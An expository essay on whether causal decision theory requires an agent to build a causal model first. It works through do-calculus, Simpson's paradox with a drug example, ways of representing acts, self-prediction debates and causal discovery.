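# Whether causal decision theory requires an agent to build a causal model first

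## The decision rule and what it needs

According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would bring about the best results. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s as a rival to evidential decision theory, on which an agent should choose the act that would come as the best news. The two theories agree about most everyday choices but differ when an act is a sign of something good or bad without causing it. Since the 1990s, several writers have restated causal decision theory using the tools that statisticians and computer scientists use for causal inference. This made the theory exact, but the central quantity in the restated rule has a meaning only relative to a model of what causes what, and an agent with a real choice to make may have no such model.

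Both theories use the same basic terms. An act is something the agent can choose. A state is a condition that holds whatever the agent chooses, such as tomorrow's weather. An outcome is what an act and a state produce together, and its utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities are the agent's credences, or degrees of belief.

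The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* opens its chapter on the two theories with the traditional method, in which the agent draws up a table of acts, states and outcomes and weights each outcome by the credence in its state. The method works only if the states are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example in which they are not. A student argues that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, and so decides not to study. The argument goes wrong because studying makes passing more likely, so passing and failing can't be used as states in the table. The student needs to know that studying has this effect before the table is of any use.

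### Two ways to weight an outcome

One remedy is to let the probabilities vary with the act. The evidential rule does this with ordinary conditional probability, and the agent chooses the act a with the highest value of

Σ P(y | a) · U(a, y), summed over outcomes y,

where P(y | a) is the probability of a and y together divided by the probability of a. For the student this gives the right answer, since passing is more probable given studying than given not studying.

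Conditional probability, however, measures how strongly one event is evidence for another, and an event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence it will land heads again, but the first toss has no effect on the second. In *Causation and Decision Theory*, the computer scientist Pearl (2021) writes that people who acted on conditional probabilities without further thought would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely and tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

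The interventional rule replaces the conditional probability with a different quantity:

Σ P(y | do(a)) · U(a, y), summed over outcomes y.

In Pearl's notation, P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y if something sets the act to a from outside, regardless of what would normally have led to it. The rule goes back to 1994, when Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the quarrel between the two camps was misplaced. They thought it depended on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring that event about. Hitchcock extended their proposal in 2016 in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. Older versions of causal decision theory, such as those of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, have no do-operator and put the causal information into the states.

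### A drug and a misleading correlation

Suppose a patient has to decide whether to take a drug and does not know their own blood pressure. Let A stand for taking the drug, B for having high blood pressure and Y for recovering. Half of all patients have high blood pressure, so P(B) = 0.5. Those who have it take the drug with probability 0.8, and those who do not take it with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 past patients, the figures would come out like this:

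| Patients | Number | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, took the drug | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| High blood pressure, no drug | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Normal blood pressure, took the drug | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Normal blood pressure, no drug | 400 | 320 | 0.8 |

Recovery is worth 100 to the patient, and taking the drug subtracts 5. An outcome here specifies both whether the patient recovers and whether they take the drug, so recovering with the drug is worth 95 and failing to recover with it is worth −5.

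Of the 500 people who took the drug, 290 recovered, so P(Y | A) is 0.58. Of the 500 who did not, 350 recovered, a rate of 0.70. The evidential value of taking the drug is therefore 0.58 × 95 − 0.42 × 5, or 53, against 70 for not taking it. The evidential rule favours refusing the drug if applied to these figures as they stand.

Yet in each blood-pressure group the people who took the drug did better than the people who did not. The overall rates reverse the order because 400 of the 500 drug-takers had high blood pressure, and people with high blood pressure recover less often whether or not they take the drug. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) works through a similar table, in which one treatment has the higher recovery rate overall, 56 per cent against 54, but the lower rate in both subgroups. It concludes that raw data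 cannot show which treatment is better without added causal assumptions.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is one way to write such assumptions down. Its arrows run from variables to their direct effects, and no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Each variable also has a probability distribution given its direct causes. Which causes count as direct depends on the variables chosen, so an arrow from the drug to recovery may stand for a long chain of chemistry that the graph leaves out. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another.

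A natural graph for the drug example has three arrows. High blood pressure affects both whether people take the drug (B → A) and their recovery (B → Y), and the drug also affects recovery (A → Y). Blood pressure is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the act and the outcome.

The causal Markov condition, which connects the arrows to probabilities, is that a variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine, but the banana has no effect on the migraine. Her banana eating and migraines are therefore correlated, but once it is known whether she has the deficiency, whether she ate a banana gives no further information about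 the migraine.

The condition is an assumption about the world and about the choice of variables, and its defenders justify it in different ways. Pearl derives it from the idea that large-scale systems are deterministic and that the causes missing from a good model are independent of one another. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat it more as an empirical claim that holds for well-chosen variables.

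Where the condition holds, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of one factor per variable, each factor being the probability of that variable given its direct causes. For the drug graph this gives

P(b, a, y) = P(b) · P(a | b) · P(y | a, b).

An intervention sets a variable to some value in a way that cuts its dependence on its usual causes. Randomised trials aim at this. When a coin flip decides who gets a drug, education and health insurance no longer have any say in who takes it. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into the variable. In the formula, it deletes that variable's own factor and leaves the others alone:

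P(b, y | do(a)) = P(b) · P(y | a, b).

Summing over the values of b gives P(y | do(a)). The conditional probability P(y | a) is the same sum with P(b | a) in place of P(b), so the two rules differ here only in how much weight the patient puts on having high blood pressure. Under the evidential rule, the weight is 0.8 for taking the drug and 0.2 for going without, because taking the drug is a sign of high blood pressure. Under the interventional rule, it is 0.5 for both options, which changes the recommendation to taking the drug.

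In Cheryl's case, the probability that she has the deficiency is 0.2. If she has it, she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. If she doesn't, each probability is 0.1. She gains 1 unit from a banana and loses 20 from a migraine. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats the banana and about 0.12 given that she does not, so the evidential values are roughly −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, and she should abstain. Deleting the banana's own factor makes the probability of a migraine 0.26 whether or not she eats it. The interventional values are then −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so she should eat the banana.

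Despite its notation, P(y | do(a)) is not a conditional probability in the original probability space, because do(a) is not an event in that space. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that we can still treat such quantities as conditional probabilities of a certain kind, though he too begins from a causal model.

### Where the graph comes from

The drug table does not single out the graph. Suppose that the drug raises blood pressure, so that the arrow between them runs from A to B. The same 1,000 patients fit this graph equally well, since

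P(b, a, y) = P(a) · P(b | a) · P(y | a, b)

is just another way of multiplying out the same joint distribution. Deleting the act's factor now removes P(a) and leaves P(b | a) in place. The interventional probabilities then equal the conditional ones, 0.58 and 0.70, and both rules go against the drug. The patient's choice therefore depends on the direction of one arrow, and no number in the table fixes that direction. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (2008) makes the same point about a drug story of Pearl's: several causal models may fit the same statistics, and a different direction of causality may lead to a different conclusion.

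An agent without a ready-made causal model has difficulty applying the causal rule. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, note that the do-operator is defined only for distributions that come with a causal graph. They add that any distribution factorises in the required way, so reading the factors as causal is an extra requirement. In *Functional Decision Theory*, which proposes a third theory, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give an evidential rule that takes a probability distribution and any observations, and a causal rule that also takes a graph. They don't discuss how an agent might construct the graph from observation and experiment, but refer to Pearl's work.

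A paper that compares decision rules can reasonably set this matter aside, but doing so leaves out most of the work an actual agent would have to do. *Playing against Nature* (2018) distinguishes a decision maker who knows the full causal model, and so only has to do the arithmetic, from one who knows only the model's structure and one who does not know even the structure. Pearl complains that decision theorists have written a lot about utilities and relatively little about the probability of an outcome under an action. He thinks a theory must both define that probability and explain how someone arrives at it.

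The demand for a graph also conflates three questions: whether the agent must make some causal judgement before choosing, whether that judgement must take the form of a graph, and whether the graph must include the agent's own act as a variable.

The formulas alone do not settle whether an agent needs any causal judgement at all. Everitt and his co-authors also give a plainer rule, traced to the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the agent has one probability distribution over outcomes for each act. The rule works equally well with P(y | do(a)) and P(y | a), so someone has to specify which to use. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, holds that a decision problem requires only such a collection of distributions, each expressing the agent's uncertainty about what would follow if it performed the act. On this view the agent does not need a graph, but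 it is less clear that it can do without causal judgement, because a patient who estimates the probability of recovering "if I were to take the drug" must already have a view on whether the drug is to blame for the low recovery rate among those who took it. Defenders of the evidential rule face a version of the same problem. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes the dispute as one about how far rational choice needs causal information, and observes that sophisticated evidential theories in effect hold confounders fixed. This raises the question of how the agent knows which variables are confounders.

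Even if some causal judgement is unavoidable, it may not need to be expressed as arrows in a graph. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their results rely only on the independence relations a graph encodes, and that any other formalism that respects those relations would do. Dawid states causal assumptions as claims that certain probabilities stay the same whether a treatment arises naturally or by intervention. In the drug example, the patient would judge that deliberately taking the drug does not change the chance of high blood pressure, and that the chance of recovery, given blood pressure and treatment, does not depend on how the treatment came about. Those two judgements are enough to calculate P(y | do(a)). Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, by contrast, considers a diagram alone insufficient. He wants a structural model, with an equation for each variable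 in terms of its direct causes and an unobserved background term, and he defines both decision rules relative to the agent's subjective model of that reality.

In the drug graph, the act is a variable like any other, with a factor P(a | b) for how people come to take the drug. The interventional rule deletes that factor before the agent compares its options. Dawid never gives the decision a probability distribution, reasoning that the agent will choose its value. The 0.8 and 0.2 in the example describe other patients, and it is not obvious what they have to do with the patient who is now deciding.

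## How the act is represented in the model

An agent with no ready-made model has to start by representing its own act in a model. In the drug example, the model has to cover both the past patients and the one now deciding, and there are three common ways to do this. All three give a recovery probability of 0.70 with the drug and 0.55 without it, so taking it is worth 65 and refusing it 55. They differ in what the patient has to believe about their own choice.

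### A variable, a switch or a label

The simplest way is to treat the act as an ordinary variable. The patient takes the drug graph and removes the arrow from B to A before comparing the options. Read literally, this means the patient begins by believing that their own act has a cause, and that its probability is 0.8 if they have high blood pressure, 0.2 if they do not, and 0.5 overall. The patient then discards these probabilities, so any other pair in place of 0.8 and 0.2 would lead to the same 0.70 and 0.55. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) model decisions this way in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They note that once a decision has a probability, the question that divides causal from evidential decision theorists is what to do with it.

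Another way is to leave the arrows alone and add a switch. Pearl introduced this device in 1993, and Dawid calls the switch a regime indicator. In the drug graph it is a new variable F with a single arrow, F → A, and the values "take", "do not take" and "idle". When F is idle, as it was for past patients, people take the drug with the usual probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The other two settings force A to one value whatever the patient's blood pressure, so those probabilities no longer apply. The patient deciding now chooses between these two settings, and F has no probability distribution. The patient does have to believe that they can operate the switch and that doing so affects blood pressure and recovery only through the drug.

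The switch also helps show why the direction of an arrow matters. The table gives the probabilities of high blood pressure and recovery under each setting of F, first if blood pressure influences who takes the drug (B → A), then if the drug raises blood pressure (A → B).

| Setting of F | High blood pressure, if B → A | Recovery, if B → A | High blood pressure, if A → B | Recovery, if A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
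| Take | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Do not take | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Idle | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The two graphs agree on the bottom row, where all the patient's records come from, but differ on the top two rows, which the choice depends on.

Dawid's own account of a decision needs even less. It uses a decision tree with one branch for each act and a distribution at the end of each branch. The act is only a label for the distribution that applies. The drug patient would have one distribution over blood pressure and recovery labelled "take" and another labelled "do not take". They would need no opinion about how likely they are to take the drug or why people in general take it.

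Dawid wants the patient to get each distribution from people similar to themselves who all received the same treatment. But the people who received a treatment may have been unusual to begin with, so he separates the treatment someone is selected for from the treatment they actually get, and asks what would happen if the two differed. On the graph in which blood pressure influences drug-taking, the people who were going to take the drug recover with probability 0.58 if they get it, but would recover with probability 0.40 if someone stopped them. Those who were not going to take it recover with probability 0.70 without it, and would recover with probability 0.82 if someone gave it to them. Averaging over the two equal groups gives the probabilities the patient needs, 0.70 with the drug and 0.55 without it. The records contain only the 0.58 for those who took the drug and the 0.70 for those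 who didn't, because everyone in them got the treatment they were selected for. The other two numbers come from the assumption that recovery depends on blood pressure and treatment in the same way however the treatment came about.

Pearl and Dawid disagree about whether the switch adds anything. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, argues that nobody can tell where to attach it, or which probabilities it leaves unchanged, without a graph whose arrows already have a causal meaning. He thinks the switches are unnecessary once the arrows have that meaning, so he stopped drawing them. Dawid answered that he starts from a graph that already has switches, rather than adding them to a purely statistical one. He thinks Pearl's graphs have them too, only undrawn. He prefers to draw them because this makes the causal assumptions visible and lets him leave out switches for variables that nobody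 could set.

In the drug patient's case, the two men disagree mostly about notation, since both agree that the causal judgement has to come from the patient and not from the data.

### Defining causes by what decisions change

One can reverse the order and start from the decision. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter object that Pearl's account takes the idea of an intervention for granted. Suppose someone gives a person a large sum of money and tells them it is stolen. This is an intervention on the person's wealth alone only if the theft doesn't bother them. If it does, the gift affects their happiness directly as well as through their wealth. One therefore has to know something about the causes of happiness before one can say what the intervention was.

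Heckerman and Shachter begin instead with acts, outcomes and states, where a state determines the outcome of each act. If the patient thinks only about recovery, there are four states: they would recover either way, only with the drug, only without it, or not at all. Nobody can observe which state is true, because the patient cannot both take the drug and refuse it.

A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every state the agent considers possible, it would have the same value whatever the agent chose, and responsive otherwise. The patient who thinks the drug has no effect on blood pressure treats blood pressure as unresponsive and recovery as responsive. Heckerman and Shachter define the causes of x, relative to a decision, as a smallest set of variables C such that x can differ between two acts only if something in C differs too.

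In Heckerman and Shachter's main example, a doctor decides whether to recommend a treatment, and the patient then does or does not take it and is or is not cured. Each of the two acts has four possible results, and a state specifies the result of each act, so there are 16 states. Heckerman and Shachter rule out the four in which the recommendation would change whether the patient is cured but not whether the patient takes the treatment. In the remaining 12, the recommendation can affect the cure only by affecting whether the patient takes the treatment. Taking the treatment is therefore a cause of the cure, relative to the decision to recommend it.

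In the drug example, this means that blood pressure isn't a cause of recovery relative to the patient's decision, since the decision doesn't change it. To call it a cause, the patient would have to imagine a further decision that did change it, such as whether to take a second medicine. Heckerman and Shachter accept this odd consequence and think it makes causal claims more precise. In their earlier *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, they also accept that causes are subjective. One person may believe that smoking causes lung cancer and another that a gene causes both the cancer and the smoking, and both are "correct" as long as they decide in accordance with their beliefs.

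Heckerman and Shachter define cause without mentioning causes, so their definition is not itself circular. But the agent still has to answer the question "Will x be the same however I choose?" Heckerman and Shachter assume that this is easy, and report that in their experience decision makers are comfortable answering it, though they could still be wrong. For the drug patient, asking whether their blood pressure would be the same either way is asking whether there is a path of arrows from A to B, which the 1,000 records did not settle. The agent therefore has to answer a causal question to apply the definition, so the circularity has moved from the definition to the agent's answers.

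The move still saves the agent some work. The patient has to consider only what their own decision would change, not why other people take the drug or what causes high blood pressure. To choose an act, the patient may not even need to settle every question about responsiveness. Suppose someone bets on a fair coin. Whether they win is responsive to their bet, because for any given toss one bet wins and the other loses, but the probability of winning is one half either way. Since expected utility depends only on the probabilities, the bettor could leave out the arrow from the bet to winning without affecting their choice. Heckerman and Shachter agree that an ordinary influence diagram, which shows how probabilities depend on decisions, is adequate for making decisions. They want the causal version for reasoning about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

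### Probabilities for one's own acts

If the act is an ordinary variable, the patient starts with a credence of 0.5 that they will take the drug. Several philosophers think nobody can sensibly have such a credence while deciding. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends this view with an argument about betting.

Suppose someone offers the patient a bet that costs 6 and pays 10 if they take the drug, in the same units as their utilities. Taking the drug with the bet is worth 65 + 10 − 6 = 69. This is better than taking the drug without the bet (65), refusing it without the bet (55) or refusing it with the bet (49). The patient should accept the bet at any price below 10, so the betting rate is 1. If credences are betting rates, the patient is certain that they will take the drug. Levi also holds that someone choosing between options must regard each of them as a serious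 possibility. A patient who is certain to take the drug therefore has only one option, so there is nothing to apply a decision rule to. To avoid this result, Levi gives up credences in one's own options. He claims that they can't be used to work out expected values and so have no use in deliberation, though he doesn't say that having them is contradictory.

The weak point is the link between credences and bets. Liu and Price explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) that a bet on one's own act adds a reward to one of the options. If the patient could pay 5 for a bet that returned 20 if they refused the drug, refusing would be worth 70 and they would refuse. The bet would change their choice without measuring any belief. Rabinowicz accepts in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* that betting rates fail here, but denies that credences must fail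 with them. Hájek also rejects the main arguments for Levi's view in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), and suggests several uses that such credences might have.

Levi had also used his thesis against causal decision theory, which he thought required agents to predict their own acts. The philosopher James Joyce replied in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002) that nothing in the theory requires this. The formula that Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives for the value of an act is

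U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K), summed over dependency hypotheses K,

where a dependency hypothesis is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. No probability of A appears in it, and none appears in the interventional rule. Joyce nonetheless thinks that agents do have beliefs about what they will do, and that any plausible account of free agency needs them, even though they play no part in justifying the act. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts.

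Liu and Price think the two sides differ mainly over words. Joyce holds that, while deliberating, a rational agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do, which is close to what Levi defended.

As Joyce says, the formula contains no act probabilities, but they can still affect the result through P(K). Suppose the patient thinks of themselves as a typical member of the population and grows more confident that they will take the drug. Their credence in having high blood pressure then rises from 0.5 towards 0.8, and the values of taking and refusing fall from 65 and 55 towards 53 and 40. Taking the drug still has the higher value only because the drug helps in both blood-pressure groups. If it helped one group and harmed the other, the patient's prediction of their own act could change the recommendation. The patient can prevent this by ignoring evidence about their own likely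 choice. Representing the act as a label isn't enough, because the patient still has to say how probable high blood pressure is.

### Movement, decision or disposition

So far, A has meant swallowing the drug. It could also mean deciding to swallow it, or being disposed to decide that way. The choice between these meanings makes no difference for the drug patient, as long as deciding to take the drug affects recovery only by leading the patient to swallow it. But a decision can sometimes have effects even if the agent never carries it out.

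Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, illustrates this with a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if a brain scanner detects at midnight that they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The reward depends only on the scanner's reading, which has already been taken by noon, so by then they no longer have a reason to drink.

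Suppose the scanner is perfect and the illness is as bad as losing $100. If the agent's variable is the drinking, intervening on it does not change the reading. Let q be the credence that the reading was favourable. Drinking is then worth 10,000q − 100 and not drinking is worth 10,000q, so the interventional rule recommends not drinking for any value of q. If the variable is instead a firm decision made before midnight, intervening on it changes both the reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink is then worth 9,900 and deciding not to is worth nothing, so the rule recommends deciding to drink. The agent's beliefs, utilities and decision rule are the same in both cases, but the recommendations are opposite. Because the rule compares settings of a variable, it yields no recommendation until someone specifies which variable to use.

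Spohn draws a separate node for the decision, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that produce the act. In the toxin puzzle, this node is a common cause of the reading and the drinking. If one leaves the node out, the two events are still connected, and Spohn draws an arrow from the drinking to the earlier reading. He describes this arrow as what remains of the hidden common cause, and he does not believe in backwards causation.

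Spohn handles Newcomb's problem in the same way. In this problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave behind a visible thousand. Causal decision theorists usually recommend taking both, but Spohn recommends taking only the closed box, because he holds that the agent's decision came before the prediction and influenced it. He considers this a causal argument, since he doesn't think a mere correlation between act and outcome is a reason to act. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless, he would tell a person who wants to smoke to go ahead. If the desire caused the cancer by a route other than smoking, he would tell them not to smoke, because a rational person would avoid having the desire.

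The argument depends on when the decision happens. Spohn's diagrams show that if the agent decides only at noon, after the scan, not drinking is best. Someone facing Newcomb's problem may first hear of it while standing in front of the boxes, and Spohn has to say that they were already committed and discovered this by deliberating. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. Because the timing matters, an agent without a model also has to find out where its own decision falls among the other events.

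Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, moves the intervention from the decision to the procedure that produces it. MacDermott and colleagues show the difference with mechanised causal graphs, in which each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, that fixes how the variable depends on its other direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Causal decision theory sets the decision and cuts the arrow to it from the rule, so a prediction based on the rule doesn't change. Functional decision theory sets the rule, so the prediction changes along with the decision.

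The LessWrong forum post *Decision theory* lists a similar range of nodes: the agent's action, the physical circuitry behind it, and the output of the abstract algorithm the agent runs. The post notes that Pearl's method works with any of them and leaves the choice open. In Newcomb's problem, setting the action leads the agent to take both boxes, while setting either of the other nodes leads it to take one.

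An agent that chooses a node to represent its act must also be clear about what it would mean to set that node. MacDermott and colleagues require a causal model to specify how to intervene on each variable and how to measure it. In their example, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with identical source code. Each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. "Changing my policy" could mean altering the compiled program in one machine, which would not affect the opponent, or changing how the code compiles everywhere, which would change the opponent as well. These two meanings give different graphs, and the agent defects on the first and cooperates on the second.

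The second kind of intervention is also much harder to learn about. An agent can, at least in principle, learn the effects of an act from an experiment in which an outsider assigned the act at random to similar agents. The experimenter could assign whole decision rules in the same way. But nobody can run a trial in which a piece of code compiles differently everywhere, and MacDermott and colleagues say that there is as yet no account, even in principle, of how a functional decision theorist could learn the effects of such a change. An agent starting without a model therefore has a clearer way to build one around its acts than around its algorithm, though this doesn't prove that functional decision theory picks the wrong node.

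The agent also cannot decide which node represents the act by asking which node would bring the best results. That would treat the choice of node as an act, and the agent would need a model that represents this act too.

### Acts with more than one effect

An agent that chooses the movement as its node may still describe it too coarsely. Suppose that half the people who take the drug take it with food and half on an empty stomach, regardless of their blood pressure. If everyone took it with food, 85 per cent would recover, and if everyone took it on an empty stomach, 55 per cent would. The average is 70 per cent, as before. A patient who cannot eat can only take the drug on an empty stomach, which is worth 50, while refusing it is worth 55. If the model treats "taking the drug" as a single act, that act has the higher expected utility in the model, but this patient would be better off refusing.

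Heckerman and Shachter describe a case in which a doctor can give a patient a drug secretly. If the drug works chemically, it makes no difference whether the patient knows. If it works only as a placebo, its effect depends on whether the patient knows, so there is no single probability of recovery given that "the patient gets the drug".

Heckerman and Shachter describe a test that decision analysts use to detect vague variables. A variable passes if a clairvoyant who could see the past, present and future could say which value it had. "Cardiovascular status" fails, but the average diameter of the major coronary arteries, measured a year from now, passes. The test is useful for outcomes but too weak for acts. A clairvoyant could say whether the patient swallowed a tablet, but that description covers taking it both with and without food. The patient has to divide the act until the remaining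 differences don't matter to recovery, and to know which differences matter, they need some idea of how the drug works.

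## Working out P(y | do(a)) from a graph and data

Once the patient has settled which act they are considering, they need a probability of recovery for each option. If blood pressure influences who takes the drug, the calculation is short. The two blood-pressure groups are equal in size, so the patient takes the plain average of their recovery rates. With the drug this gives

P(Y | do(take)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

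Without the drug it gives

P(Y | do(refuse)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55.

The same calculation can be done with numbers of patients. If all 1,000 people in the records had taken the drug, 250 of the 500 with high blood pressure and 450 of the other 500 would have recovered, for a total of 700. If nobody had taken it, 150 and 400 would have recovered, for a total of 550. The drug is therefore the better choice.

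Statisticians call this adjusting for blood pressure. Each group's weight is its share of the whole population. In the table from *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, adjusting turns one treatment's narrow overall lead into a deficit of about 20 percentage points. The method needs records of every combination of treatment and blood pressure. If everyone with high blood pressure had taken the drug, we could not tell from the records how often they recover without it.

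Sometimes the patient can decide with even less information. For someone with high blood pressure, taking the drug is worth 45 and refusing it is worth 30. For someone with normal blood pressure, taking it is worth 85 and refusing it is worth 80. Taking the drug is therefore better no matter how common high blood pressure is, as long as the drug does not change who has it.

### When to adjust

In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) explains the back-door criterion, a test for deciding which variables to adjust for. A path is any chain of arrows that joins the act to the outcome, whichever way the arrows point. If a path starts with an arrow into the act, any correlation it carries is not an effect of the act. The agent should adjust for a set of variables that blocks every path of this kind and contains no effects of the act. In the drug graph, the only such path is A ← B → Y.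 Adjusting for B blocks it, because among people with the same blood pressure, taking the drug is no longer a sign of anything else that affects recovery.

Suppose instead that the drug raises blood pressure. No arrow leads into A, so there is no back-door path to block, and B is an effect of the act, so the patient should not adjust for it. The patient should use the raw rates, 0.58 with the drug and 0.70 without it, and refuse the drug. Adjusting for B would again give 0.70 and 0.55, but those rates apply to a drug that doesn't change blood pressure. This drug raises the share of people with high blood pressure from 20 per cent to 80 per cent, and the harm from that outweighs the drug's benefit within each group.

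The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real example with the same structure. Birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they prevent pregnancy, which also causes clots. Someone deciding whether to take the pill wants to know the net effect. Comparing only women who are pregnant, or only women who are not, would leave out the effect the pill has by preventing pregnancy.

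Pearl shows that adjusting for a variable that comes before the act can give the wrong answer, even though in these examples it works to adjust for whatever comes before the act and ignore whatever comes after it. Suppose that worry about health makes people more likely to take the drug and also raises their blood pressure, that a poor diet raises blood pressure and hinders recovery, and that blood pressure itself affects neither drug-taking nor recovery. The path from A to Y through worry, blood pressure and diet has two arrows meeting at blood pressure, and such a path carries no correlation unless someone adjusts for the variable where the arrows meet. Among people with high blood pressure, those who do not worry are more likely to have a poor diet, since something must have raised their blood pressure. Adjusting for blood pressure would therefore create a misleading correlation between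 the drug and recovery. On this graph the raw rates are correct and the patient should refuse the drug, even if a nurse measured everyone's blood pressure before anyone took it.

Adjusting for one confounder may also leave others. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't. Within every age group, smokers get lower grades, but within every combination of age and parental income, they get higher grades again. In principle, the result could keep reversing as more variables are added, and one cannot tell from the statistics where to stop.

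### Why more patients would not help

Data from a million patients instead of 1,000 would give more exact rates but would not reveal the direction of the arrow between the drug and blood pressure, because both graphs can match any rates.

The two graphs differ only in the order in which they factor the same joint distribution, so each new record is equally probable under both. A patient who starts out thinking the graphs equally likely will still think so after a million records.

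*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) works through a smaller case with two lights, where one light controls the other but the observer does not know which. Each light is on half the time, and if the controlling light is on, the other is on with probability 3/4. Seeing both lights on leaves the two hypotheses at 1/2 each, and no number of further passive observations would change that. If the observer instead switches the green light on by hand and then sees the other light on, the two hypotheses are no longer equally likely. This outcome had probability 3/4 if the green light is in control but only 1/2 if it is not, because switching on a light that controls nothing has no effect on the other. The probability that the green light is in control therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/5.

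*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives a graphical test for when two causal graphs are equivalent in this sense. Data can contradict a graph with missing arrows, because the missing arrows imply that some variables are independent. A graph that joins every pair of variables implies no independence, so it fits any table. The drug example is an extreme case because there are six such graphs for the drug, blood pressure and recovery, one for each possible order of the variables, and data can't rule out any of them.

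### Evidence that separates the graphs

Timing is the easiest kind of extra evidence to get. If the records show that blood pressure was high before the patient first took the drug, the drug did not raise it. This rules out the graph with an arrow from A to B, but not the one with worry and diet. Background knowledge that isn't in the table can narrow the choice of graph further. For example, a doctor may know that colleagues prescribe this drug to people with high blood pressure, or that nothing in its chemistry acts on the blood vessels.

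One could also record more variables instead of more patients. Suppose half the patients live next to a pharmacy, and 60 per cent of them take the drug, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If the drug raises blood pressure, 56 per cent of the people near a pharmacy should have high blood pressure, compared with 44 per cent of those further away. If blood pressure instead influences whether people take the drug, the rate of high blood pressure should be 50 per cent in both groups.

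Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, sets out the general reasoning behind inferences like this. It assumes that if two quantities are correlated, one causes the other or they have a common cause, and that uncorrelated quantities have no such link. If the data also include every common cause of the variables in them, some patterns of correlation are compatible with only one causal order. In Papineau's example, anxiety and body weight are each correlated with high blood pressure but not with each other. It follows that each influences blood pressure, because they would be correlated if blood pressure influenced both.

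The third assumption is the most likely to fail. Papineau points out that social class might cause both anxiety and high blood pressure, in which case the correlations would be the same but anxiety would have no effect on blood pressure. In the pharmacy example, older people might live closer to pharmacies and also have higher blood pressure. According to Papineau, epidemiologists tend to think that choosing variables carefully can deal with hidden common causes, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials. He also notes that some further variable could always settle the causal order in theory, but such a variable may not exist.

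An agent that learns a graph in this way does not have to assume the direction of any particular arrow, but it still has to assume general principles about how causes show up in statistics and judge that no important variable is missing.

### The whole model, the graph alone, or neither

An agent that knows the graph and all its probabilities only has to calculate P(y | do(a)). An agent that knows only the graph must also estimate the probabilities. The simplest method is to keep a count for each case, and the graph determines which counts to keep and how to combine them. For example, suppose the patient starts as though they had seen one recovery and one failure among people with normal blood pressure who took the drug. Adding the 90 recoveries out of 100 in the records brings the estimate to 91/102, or about 0.89.

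In *Playing against Nature*, a simulated doctor learns this way. Each patient has one of two diseases, and the doctor chooses between a pill and surgery, both of which carry a risk of death. The doctor knows the graph but begins with random beliefs about the probabilities. In each round it treats its current beliefs as true, picks the treatment with the best chance of survival and then updates its counts. The experiment compared the doctor with an agent that chose at random and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward from each act without using a graph. Over 20 rounds Q-learning did better, and the doctor did no better than chance until about the eleventh round. The doctor was close behind Q-learning over 50 rounds, slightly ahead over 100 and nearly level with it over 200.

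This is weak evidence for the usefulness of a graph, at least for an agent that can keep trying the same few acts. The test was also easy, because the simulation returned the most likely result of each treatment instead of drawing one at random, and the agent with the graph could see every variable at the end of a round. The graph did make it possible to explain a choice and to reason about treatments the doctor had not given.

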